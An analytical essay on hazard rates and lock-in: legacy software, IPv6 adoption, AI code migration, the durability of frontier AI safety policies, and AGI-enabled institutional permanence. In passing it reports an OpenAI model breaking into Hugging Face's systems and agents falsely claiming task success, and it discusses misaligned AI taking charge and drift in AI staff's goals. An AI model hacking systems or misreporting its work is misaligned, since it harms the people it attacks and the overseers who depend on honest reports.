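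Funding and priorities also changed. In 2022, Congress gave the IRS $80 billion to spend over several years, but it later took back $20 billion. The agency spent about $1.5 billion on modernization in fiscal year 2024, then paused its programs in March 2025 to reconsider its priorities, as GAO reported that September. The master file was still in use in April 2026. A ten-year replacement project needs continued support through several budgets and at least two presidential elections, while the old system stays in use by default.

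### From IPv4 to IPv6

A shared standard can be harder to replace than a single system because no one owner can decide to switch. Every device on the internet needs an address to send and receive data, but version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, too few to meet the need. Engineers created IPv6 in 1998 to solve the shortage, as Slashdot's *IPv6 Usage Reaches Historic 50% Across Google Services* (2026) recounts. IPv6 offers 2^128 addresses, far more than anyone is likely to need.

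On 28 March 2026, 28 years later, the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 first passed 50%. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that it had reached 49.56% in June 2025 and then stalled for months. The share ranges from 73% in France and 72% in India to 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt.

Other measures give lower figures. The sources that Ford's organization tracks average 43%. The network engineer Randy Bush objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large Seattle exchange where networks connect to each other.

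These figures measure the adoption of IPv6, not how many networks have given up IPv4. The two versions don't work together directly, so even if 90% of a company's customers have moved to IPv6, it still has to support IPv4 to reach the other 10%. Early movers therefore pay to run both versions until nearly everyone else has moved. Network operators have also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which makes the shortage of addresses less urgent.

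Two related technologies, 6to4 and Teredo, which carried IPv6 data across networks that supported only IPv4, fell out of use quickly. In 2008, most people who reached Google over IPv6 used one of them. By 2010, Ford notes, more people were using direct IPv6 connections, and the two tools all but disappeared soon afterwards. A user with a direct connection could stop using them without waiting for anyone else, and hardly anything else depended on them. They were also designed to be temporary, so they aren't typical of old standards. But they shared an engineering community and an internet with IPv4, which suggests that ease of switching explains much of why they disappeared and IPv4 didn't.

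### How well AI translates old code

AI could lower switching costs by translating old programs into modern languages. In *Code Migration*, an independent evaluation from October 2026, Vals AI gave each AI model working programs to rebuild in another language and checked the results with tests the model hadn't seen. Ten of the 40 original programs were in COBOL, and the rest were in modern languages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.83% of the tests at an average cost of about $46 per translation.

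A payroll system that passed 70% of its tests would be useless. Vals AI reports that in the 120 translations between modern languages, only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any program completely, and it did so six times. That part of the analysis doesn't discuss the two highest-scoring models, which may have done better.

The COBOL results may also understate what AI can do. Nine of the top twelve models scored about 70% on the COBOL programs, a figure calculated from their overall and modern-language scores. Models that differ so much in ability are unlikely to get about the same score by chance. They may have rebuilt seven of the ten programs almost perfectly and failed the other three because of a fault in the tests. Vals AI has since released a new version of the benchmark with revised tests.

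Official projects suggest that people still have to do much of the work when AI is used to convert old code. A US Air Force team used several language models to turn COBOL and another old language into a Java application. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI* quotes the project's technology chief, who says that the Java code from a first translation can often be incoherent. He credits the project's success to models that reason step by step and to the experts who worked with them. An IRS employee told Government Executive in April 2026 that managers expected AI to convert old systems very quickly, but that staff didn't yet have the right tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found gaps in the IRS's AI skills.

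A careful migration can involve testing and documentation as well as translation. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how Mistral, a French AI company, moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, another old language, to C++ for a European energy operator. The program, which simulates underground reservoirs, had no test suite or central documentation, so Mistral built a system to compare the numerical results of the old and new versions and had AI agents document the code before they translated it. This is the developer's own account of a success, so it isn't evidence of how often such projects fail.

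### What cheaper migration would change

The systems in the GAO report aged when people had to rewrite software by hand. Their age is weak evidence of how much longer they will stay in use once AI can do much of that work.

If AI cut the cost of an attempt to replace the fifty-year-old system in the table above from $900 million to $300 million, the time to break even would fall from 60 years to 20. If better checking also raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the time would fall to about 12 years, close to what it was when the system was ten years old. The hazard rate could then rise sharply for many old systems at once, whatever their age.

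AI could also make old systems cheaper to keep. A model that understands COBOL can fill in for retired programmers and help document forgotten rules. If this cuts the yearly saving from a modern system from $30 million to $10 million, a replacement attempt that costs only $300 million and has a 50% chance of success again takes 60 years to break even. So AI might keep some systems that seem ready for replacement in use longer.

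Testing will often be the main obstacle. A translated tax program that handles 99.99% of 100 million accounts correctly still gets 10,000 wrong. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) considers several ways to check a translation, including mathematical proof, comparison with a known correct version, expert review and a second AI model as judge, and finds that none fully solves the problem. AI judges, for example, often lack knowledge of the specialized IBM software that COBOL programs work with. An AI agent's own report of success is also unreliable. In *Legacy-Bench*, a test of older models by the software company Factory, the agent wrongly treated the task as solved in 97% of failures.

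Owners can run the old and new systems side by side on the same data and investigate every difference. This takes time, because some rules apply only at the end of a tax year or in rare cases. If the old program has miscalculated a benefit for thirty years, the owners also have to decide whether to keep the error in the new system or correct it and change what people receive.

Someone also has to accept liability for new mistakes. A bank that charges customers the wrong interest after a migration may have to compensate them, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. Its managers may prefer the old system's known faults, even if the new one would make fewer errors overall. Cheap code translation doesn't remove this risk, although insurance or a contract with the supplier could shift some of it.

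The surrounding equipment and data may need replacing too. IBM argues that translating code does not modernize the platform it runs on. The company sells mainframes, the large computers that run much of the world's COBOL, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the point applies to the master file, because even a perfect Java version would have to exchange data with hundreds of other applications.

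When many independent owners have to move together, AI can help each with the technical work, but their decisions still depend on one another. If AI made it free to add IPv6 to every network, adoption would probably rise quickly, but each company would still need IPv4 until its last important customer or supplier had moved.

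## How long early AI rules and institutions have lasted

Governments and AI companies began writing rules for the most capable AI models only in 2023, so the oldest of these rules is little more than three years old. Several have already ended or changed a lot. Starting from the best-known reversals would inflate the reversal rate, so we need to decide which rules to count before looking at what happened to them.

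This count covers written rules that the US federal government, the EU, the UK, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted alone between September 2023 and January 2025, and that require developers of the most capable models to guard against severe harm, such as help with building weapons. Six rules qualify, and none of them is from the UK.

| Rule | Start | What changed | Status at the start of December 2026 |
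|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 Sept 2023 | Eight updates, including a full rewrite in Feb 2026 | In force, weakened |
| US executive order on AI | 30 Oct 2023 | Revocation on 20 Jan 2025 | Ended after 15 months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 18 Dec 2023 | Rewrite in Apr 2025, another announced in Aug 2026 | In force, amended |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Updates in Feb 2025, Sept 2025 and Apr 2026 | In force, amended |
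| EU AI Act | 1 Aug 2024 | Amendment in July 2026 | In force, partly delayed |
| US AI diffusion rule | 15 Jan 2025 | Rescission announced on 13 May 2025 | Ended after four months |

Both American rules ended after a new president took office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that Donald Trump revoked the AI order on his first day. The outgoing administration had issued the diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some models' weights, five days earlier. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials had instructions not to enforce the diffusion rule, but the formal notice of rescission had not yet been issued.

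The other four rules remain in use. Anthropic still listed its July version as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI applied its framework in *Path to Astra* in September, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applied Google DeepMind's framework in October.

### Whether a change weakens a rule

Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of weakening. Its first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company still promises to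 delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's promise got weaker in February 2026, though it was already less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet. It might now be able to carry on without adequate safeguards because rivals are doing so, whereas before February 2026 it would have had to change its policy publicly first.

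OpenAI's framework is harder to classify. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the second version stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Yet a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls that version clearly better than the first, partly because it gives more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The review still finds the safeguards against those models inadequate. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, which does cover harmful manipulation.

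The amendment to the EU's AI Act is also mixed evidence on how durable early AI rules are. It postponed requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the AI is built into another product, as the Council of the EU announced. It also banned more kinds of AI system and gave the EU's AI Office more power to enforce the law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

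*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest update, mostly adds requirements. It describes a stricter security standard and a new set of warning levels that trigger safeguards before a risk becomes critical.

### A crude hazard rate

By 1 December 2026, the six rules had been in force for a combined 12.6 years. Two outright endings in that time give a hazard rate of 0.16 a year, which implies a half-life of a little over four years. The table repeats the calculation for looser definitions of an ending. The figures in the last column hold only if the rate stays constant.

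| What counts as the end | Events | Years at risk | Hazard rate per year (95% range) | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ending | 2 | 12.6 | 0.16 (0.02–0.57) | 62% |
| Ending, or loss of the central promise | 3 | 11.8 | 0.25 (0.05–0.74) | 47% |
| Ending, or first time any requirement was relaxed or delayed | 5 | 8.5 | 0.59 (0.19–1.38) | 17% |
| Ending, or replacement of one version by another | 15 | 12.6 | 1.2 (0.7–2.0) | 3% |

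In the third row, the changes to OpenAI's framework and the AI Act count as weakening, regardless of what else they added. The weakening of Anthropic's policy is also dated to October 2024 instead of February 2026. In the 2024 update, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, after missing the old limit by three days.

The fourth row treats each version as a separate rule. The AGORA policy database gives some support for this strict approach, since it labels the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2024, as "defunct". Counting such labels as endings would give a hazard rate more than seven times the rate for outright endings.

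The range in the first row runs from 2% to 57% a year. There would have been only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more endings at the lowest rate, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer at the highest. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the endings were independent, and one change of government led to both. Counting both endings as one event halves the estimate to 8%, with a range from 0.2% to 44%.

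An average also obscures differences between the rules. The two American rules lasted a combined 1.6 years before both ended. None of the other four has ended outright in a combined 11 years, but that is too short a record to rule out a risk of ending as high as 27% a year.

Organizations created for AI are even harder to classify than written rules. The UK and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test AI models. Adding the two institutes to the record, up to the dates they were renamed, gives a hazard rate of 0.26 a year if a new name and a narrower mission count as an ending, and 0.13 if they don't.

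People sometimes disagree about whether an organization has ended. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's corporate structure shows why the inclusion rule matters. In October 2025, the company replaced its capped-profit structure, which limited investors' returns, with a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The old structure dated from 2019, before the period covered here. If we added it because it changed, we would also have to look for structures from 2019 that didn't change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, became stronger in April 2026, when it gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports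 and to approve the reviewers.

### Why so much has changed so soon

The liability of newness would predict high early turnover, and some of the changes do look like the result of inexperience. For example, Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI greatly speeds up AI research. The company clarified how it defines that threshold in April 2026 and revised the definition again in July, saying that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

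A change of government explains the American endings more simply than age does. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the AI order along with dozens of others on many subjects. Any order signed by a one-term president is less than four years old when his successor takes office, so a change of government will end many young orders even if their youth does not make them more likely to be revoked.

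Fast technological change is another cause, and it would make rules less durable as they age. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when those thresholds were hypothetical.

The companies also planned to revise their rules. OpenAI (2023) called its framework a "living document" in the first version, and Anthropic describes its policy the same way. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend, so frequent updates may be helping these frameworks survive. But the same flexibility let Anthropic remove its central promise without ending the policy.

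The timing of the changes suggests that age since adoption may be the wrong thing to measure. The Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose between pausing and letting less careful rivals go ahead. Risk may therefore be highest just before a rule starts to burden those it covers, much as Ruef argues that new organizations are in danger at particular steps of their founding. If so, a rule that has lasted two years without burdening anyone much has not yet been through its riskiest period.

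OpenAI's framework has been tested in this way. It requires extra safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The framework may not be the only reason for the pause, because another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, the pause is better evidence of the framework's strength than the two and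 a half years it had been in force before then.

### What three years of records can show

We can't tell from the record whether the hazard rate falls with age. The six rules had one outright ending in 5.3 combined years at risk during their first year, one in 4.2 during their second, and none in 3.0 since then. Even if the rate had stayed at 16% a year throughout, there would have been a 62% chance of no endings in those last 3.0 years at risk.

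The effect of a change in the law could also be mistaken for an effect of age. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so they can revise their frameworks but can't simply abandon them. That probably lowers the risk of abandonment for all such frameworks at the same time, whatever their age. Because the three frameworks here were published within eight months of each other, a drop in risk caused by the law would look the same as one caused by age.

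To separate these effects, we would need many more rules of different ages. Suppose the true hazard rate halves from 16% to 8% after the first few years. We would need about 600 combined years of records, split evenly between young and old rules, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, so collecting that many records from those companies alone would take about fifty years.

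Even those twelve would leave out some early failures. METR notes that sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish such policies and that four more joined later. A company that made the promise and never kept it wouldn't appear in a record of published policies, just as founders who give up early don't appear in a business register.

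## Whether advanced AI would make arrangements harden with age

The records are too short to show whether early AI rules are hardening, so people who expect advanced AI to make arrangements last much longer rely on arguments about what the technology would allow. The fullest of these is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It claims only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it.

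An institution can start out very safe without hardening as it ages. If AI cut an institution's hazard rate at its founding and the rate then stayed constant, the institution might last for centuries, but it would be no safer at age 200 than when new. So it matters whether each step in the argument lowers the hazard once or keeps lowering it.

### Building an institution to last

Written rules can last for centuries, but the people who wrote them can't explain how they apply to inventions they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an institution's goals in a mind that can judge new cases, which could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has discussed many hard cases with the founders. Error correction and copies in many places would protect this mind, as they protect a model's weights. This would lower the hazard rate once, but the rate wouldn't keep falling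 with age, because a perfect record can't become more accurate.

The institution also needs staff who share its goals. Human regimes fall when soldiers stop obeying and change course when leaders die, but loyal AI staff wouldn't stage a coup and needn't die or retire. This too would lower the hazard once, rather than continuing to lower it as the institution ages. Removing death alone may add little durability. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing.

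Loyal AI staff would require a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to solve only an easy version of it, because the institution could settle for human-level AI, spend heavily on testing, and ban unaligned systems that might outperform its own. If nobody solves even that version, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

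Even loyal AI staff have to keep learning, and learning could change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier version, or restart the original mind to settle hard cases. The philosopher William MacAskill, who develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares restarting the original mind to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. Such checks would mainly stop the hazard from rising, but they could also lower it a little each year if the institution learns from the mistakes it catches.

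Tests of today's AI agents give a little evidence on whether AI staff become more dependable as they work. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* describes Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. He found that a falling hazard, with a Weibull κ of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, may fit as well as a constant one. With κ = 0.7, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 3% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. Sorting could produce the falling hazard if some tasks suit the agent better than others. Reliability over hours of work is also weak evidence of loyalty over decades.

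Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would also need to keep its opponents from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. A hundredfold fall in price would bring that below $900. Most of the protection would come when enforcement begins, though cheaper monitoring could add to it for a while.

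Finally, there must be no outside power strong enough to overthrow the institution. A world government would meet this condition. MacAskill writes that even without one, several powers could hold their territory indefinitely if defending it became far easier than attacking it. In *How to make the future better*, he adds that whoever first seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could make some commitments irrevocable, so even countries that remained rivals could bind themselves. Each of these changes would lower the hazard once, when the rivalry ended or the commitment took effect.

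Two of MacAskill's other mechanisms would work more gradually. New inventions have often upset existing powers, but there would be fewer left to make as a civilization approached technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered every major technology. And if people could choose the values of the AIs and children they create, each new generation might contain fewer dissenters.

| Step | What it would prevent | Effect on the hazard |
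|---|---|---|
| Goals stored in copied minds | Lost or garbled rules | Drops once |
| AI staff with the same goals | Coups and succession crises | Drops once |
| Resets and testing | Drift in the staff's goals | Stops it rising; may lower it slowly |
| AI enforcement | Rebellion | Drops once, then perhaps a little further |
| No stronger rival | Conquest | Drops once |
| Technological maturity | Upheaval from inventions | Falls gradually |
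| Chosen values in new generations | Dissent | Falls gradually |

### Turning ten years into forever

MacAskill also describes how entrenchment can reinforce itself, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process and point out that it lets founders begin before they have the technology for permanence or have agreed on what to make permanent.

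For leaders to have any chance of ruling forever, their risk of losing power in each period must shrink, even if each period is longer than the last. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and leaders have a 95% chance of getting through each one. Their chance of lasting n periods, or 10(2ⁿ − 1) years, is 0.95ⁿ, so the hazard falls roughly as 1/t. They have about a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years but are certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t², and they have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

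MacAskill gives good reasons to think that leaders would try to entrench themselves, including many historical purges. It is much less clear whether they could keep reducing the chance of failure this quickly. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but this is his personal judgment.

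### Hardening without a dominant institution

Arrangements could also harden in a more ordinary way if AI makes them hard to leave. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist Brian Arthur's model of technological lock-in. In the model, the payoff from using AI depends on the quality of the results relative to the effort, and on a benefit rn, where n is the number of users and r is how much each user gains from every other user's choice.

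Suppose 900 firms use an AI system worth 5 to each of them, 100 use a rival worth 8, and each firm gains a further r = 0.01 for every firm using the same system. Staying with the popular system is worth 5 + 9 = 14 to a firm, while switching alone is worth about 8 + 1 = 9. All the firms would be better off if they switched together, but none gains by going first. In this example, the hazard falls as adoption spreads and levels off once every firm has joined, however old the system gets.

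Other processes could continue for longer. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that if scientists use AI mainly to work faster within existing theories, those theories will become more productive and therefore harder to abandon. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a hypothetical scenario for around 2049 to argue that human institutions could lose so much capacity that rebuilding it would no longer seem worth the money. Reversal would become less likely each year as skilled people left.

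Expensive equipment gives less lasting protection. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's environmental risks, notes that long-lived, costly infrastructure creates inertia. But the cost of abandoning a data centre is highest when it is new and falls as its equipment nears replacement, so the hazard could rise as the equipment ages and fall again with each round of investment.

### Why the hazard might stay steady or rise

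Some supporters of the lock-in argument find it incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information could be stored and challengers held off, but less sure that AI staff would stay loyal, because they can't identify every possible source of drift.

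The institution's hazard rate can't fall below the risk from dangers it can't reduce. The risk from natural disasters is probably very low. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, or about 1% over 10,000 years. They think an AI civilization would be safer still, since it wouldn't catch diseases and could survive for years without sunlight.

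Shared faults are more worrying. Suppose five AI judges each misread a difficult case 10% of the time. The majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies with the same blind spot. A single cyberattack could also disable many systems at once. Finnveden and colleagues raise cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because attacks might do more damage where power is centralized.

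Disputes over what the goals mean could continue as long as the world keeps changing. An AI told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether digital minds can vote, and whether a thousand copies of one mind get a thousand votes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies of the original judge the same facts in different orders to see whether they agree. An institution that feared drift enough could ban troubling ideas or halt technological progress. That would remove many sources of dispute, but it could leave the institution unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

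New technology can reopen a contest that seemed settled. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI, distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for as long as AI of a given ability exists, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Pausing development removes the step hazard while the pause lasts, but state hazard continues to build up.

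An arrangement's yearly risk of ending depends on how often it is challenged as well as how well it withstands each challenge. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of overturning a treaty. The treaty's hazard rate is about 0.5% a year if a new generation arrives every ten years, and about 10% if two arrive every year. A treaty could therefore become better at withstanding each generation and still face a higher yearly risk because generations arrive more often.

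The paper also uses an example in which a very rapid AI takeoff carries a 75% chance of losing control. That is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, which a rate of 3% a year would take about 46 years to reach. If the example is right, most of the danger to human institutions could come before any of the stabilizing technologies are ready.

AI could also raise the hazard rate by making arrangements easier to challenge, as it may already be doing for old software. It could help a law's opponents find flaws, draft a replacement and organize support. If opponents make one serious attempt at repeal every twenty years and 20% succeed, the hazard rate is about 1% a year. If AI lets them try every two years, the rate rises to about 10%, unless AI also helps the law's defenders cut the success rate.

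### Tarsney's constant rate

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out what a steady hazard would mean for attempts to improve the distant future. He models "exogenous nullifying events", which end the difference an action makes, either by destroying what it achieved (negative events) or by bringing about the same result anyway (positive events). If a country adopts a ban that its rivals would have forced on it fifty years later, the ban may last for centuries, but the decision to adopt it made a difference for only fifty years.

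Tarsney assumes that such events arrive at a constant rate r, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). In his simpler model, where people never settle other star systems, the expected value of an action is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the action raises the chance of reaching a better state, v is how much better that state is each year, and T is when Earth becomes uninhabitable. If r is large enough for T not to matter, this is very nearly pv/r. Halving the rate therefore doubles the value.

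In Tarsney's main example, someone spends $1 million on preventing the destruction of civilization. He deliberately sets a tiny probability that the money makes the difference, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and values civilization's survival at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The spending therefore produces an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each year the difference lasts. The same money could buy about 10,000 healthy years through public health programmes, so prevention does better only if r, the annual rate at which such differences end, is below about 0.000000012. In his other model, people settle the galaxy and the value at stake grows with the number of stars they reach. The threshold for r in that model is about 0.000135 a year, at which a difference lasts about 7,400 years on average.

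If r were 3% a year, a difference would last only 33 years on average. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for the survival of civilization, because people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it later.

His model assumes a constant rate, so it isn't evidence that the rate is constant. He chose a constant partly for simplicity and partly to set a harder test for the view that we should mostly judge actions by their effects on the far future. The model also starts a thousand years from now, so it leaves out the period in which advanced AI would first reshape institutions. His one substantive reason to doubt a steady decline in the rate is that new technologies may bring new dangers as old ones recede.

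### Three possible futures for one arrangement

The table compares three arrangements that all begin with a hazard rate of 3% a year. In the first, the rate never changes. In the second, it is 0.3/(10 + t) at age t, which halves by age ten and eventually falls as 1/t. In the third, it is 3/(10 + t)², which eventually falls as 1/t².

| Hazard | Rate at age 100 | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
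|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3% a year | 74% | 5% | effectively 0% |
| Falling as 1/t | 0.27% a year | 81% | 49% | 13% |
| Falling as 1/t² | 0.025% a year | 86% | 76% | 74% |

Only the third arrangement can last forever, and its chance of doing so is also about 74%. Nearly all of its risk comes early, so if it reaches age 100, it has a 97% chance of lasting forever. The second arrangement is much more durable than the first, but it will eventually end.

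After ten years, the three survival chances are only twelve percentage points apart, so an arrangement's survival through its first decade is very weak evidence about which future we are in. Even an arrangement that was permanent from the start would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as likely to survive the decade as one with a constant 3% hazard. Someone who had given permanence a 10% chance and a constant 3% hazard a 90% chance should raise the chance of permanence to only 13%.

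An arrangement would have to survive for about a century before its survival favoured permanence by twenty to one. Ten arrangements that each lasted a decade would provide the same evidence, but only if their risks were independent.

### Observations that would tell more

We can learn more from how an arrangement responds to pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attempt at reversal has a 50% chance of success against an ordinary rule but only 5% against a hardened one. The hardened rule is then 1.9 times as likely to survive one attempt and about seven times as likely to survive three. Three failed attempts therefore give about as much evidence of hardening as 64 quiet years.

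| What to watch | The arrangement is hardening | Its hazard is steady | AI is raising its hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the arrangement take power | It survives more easily each time | It survives about as often as before | It survives less often |
| Similar attempts at reversal | They lose support over time | Support stays about the same | They become more frequent or more successful |
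| Cost of replacing it | Rises compared with the benefits | Stays about the same | Falls |
| New generations of AI | Each does less to upset it | Each is as dangerous as the last | They arrive faster or do more to upset it |

A change of leadership is a useful test of an arrangement's durability only if the new leaders dislike the arrangement. The test is especially informative when a fixed election date sets the timing, because opponents otherwise tend to attack when they expect to win. The two American AI rules adopted since 2023 both failed this test within months of a new president taking office. Survival under several hostile governments would be much stronger evidence that a later rule had hardened than survival for the same number of years under friendly ones.

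A lack of challenges is harder to interpret. Opponents may have given up because they can't win, or they may not yet care enough to try. Asking them what they would need for a serious attempt, and whether that has become harder to get, could help distinguish these cases.

Switching costs can be measured before anyone attempts a reversal. A government that uses AI to run its benefits system could ask independent teams every two years to estimate the cost and time of replacing the AI. It could also have staff run one office without the AI for a week. If the estimates rise and the staff struggle more each time, the arrangement is probably becoming harder to reverse. If switching to another company's AI becomes cheaper each time, the government's dependence on that system is weakening, although its dependence on AI in general may still be growing.

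Institutions that rely on AI judges could test whether the judges' goals are drifting by regularly comparing the current version with the original. Auditors could give both versions the same disputed cases and record how often their answers differ. People would also need to examine the disagreements, since a judge might give a new answer because it has learned something important or because it has abandoned its original purpose.
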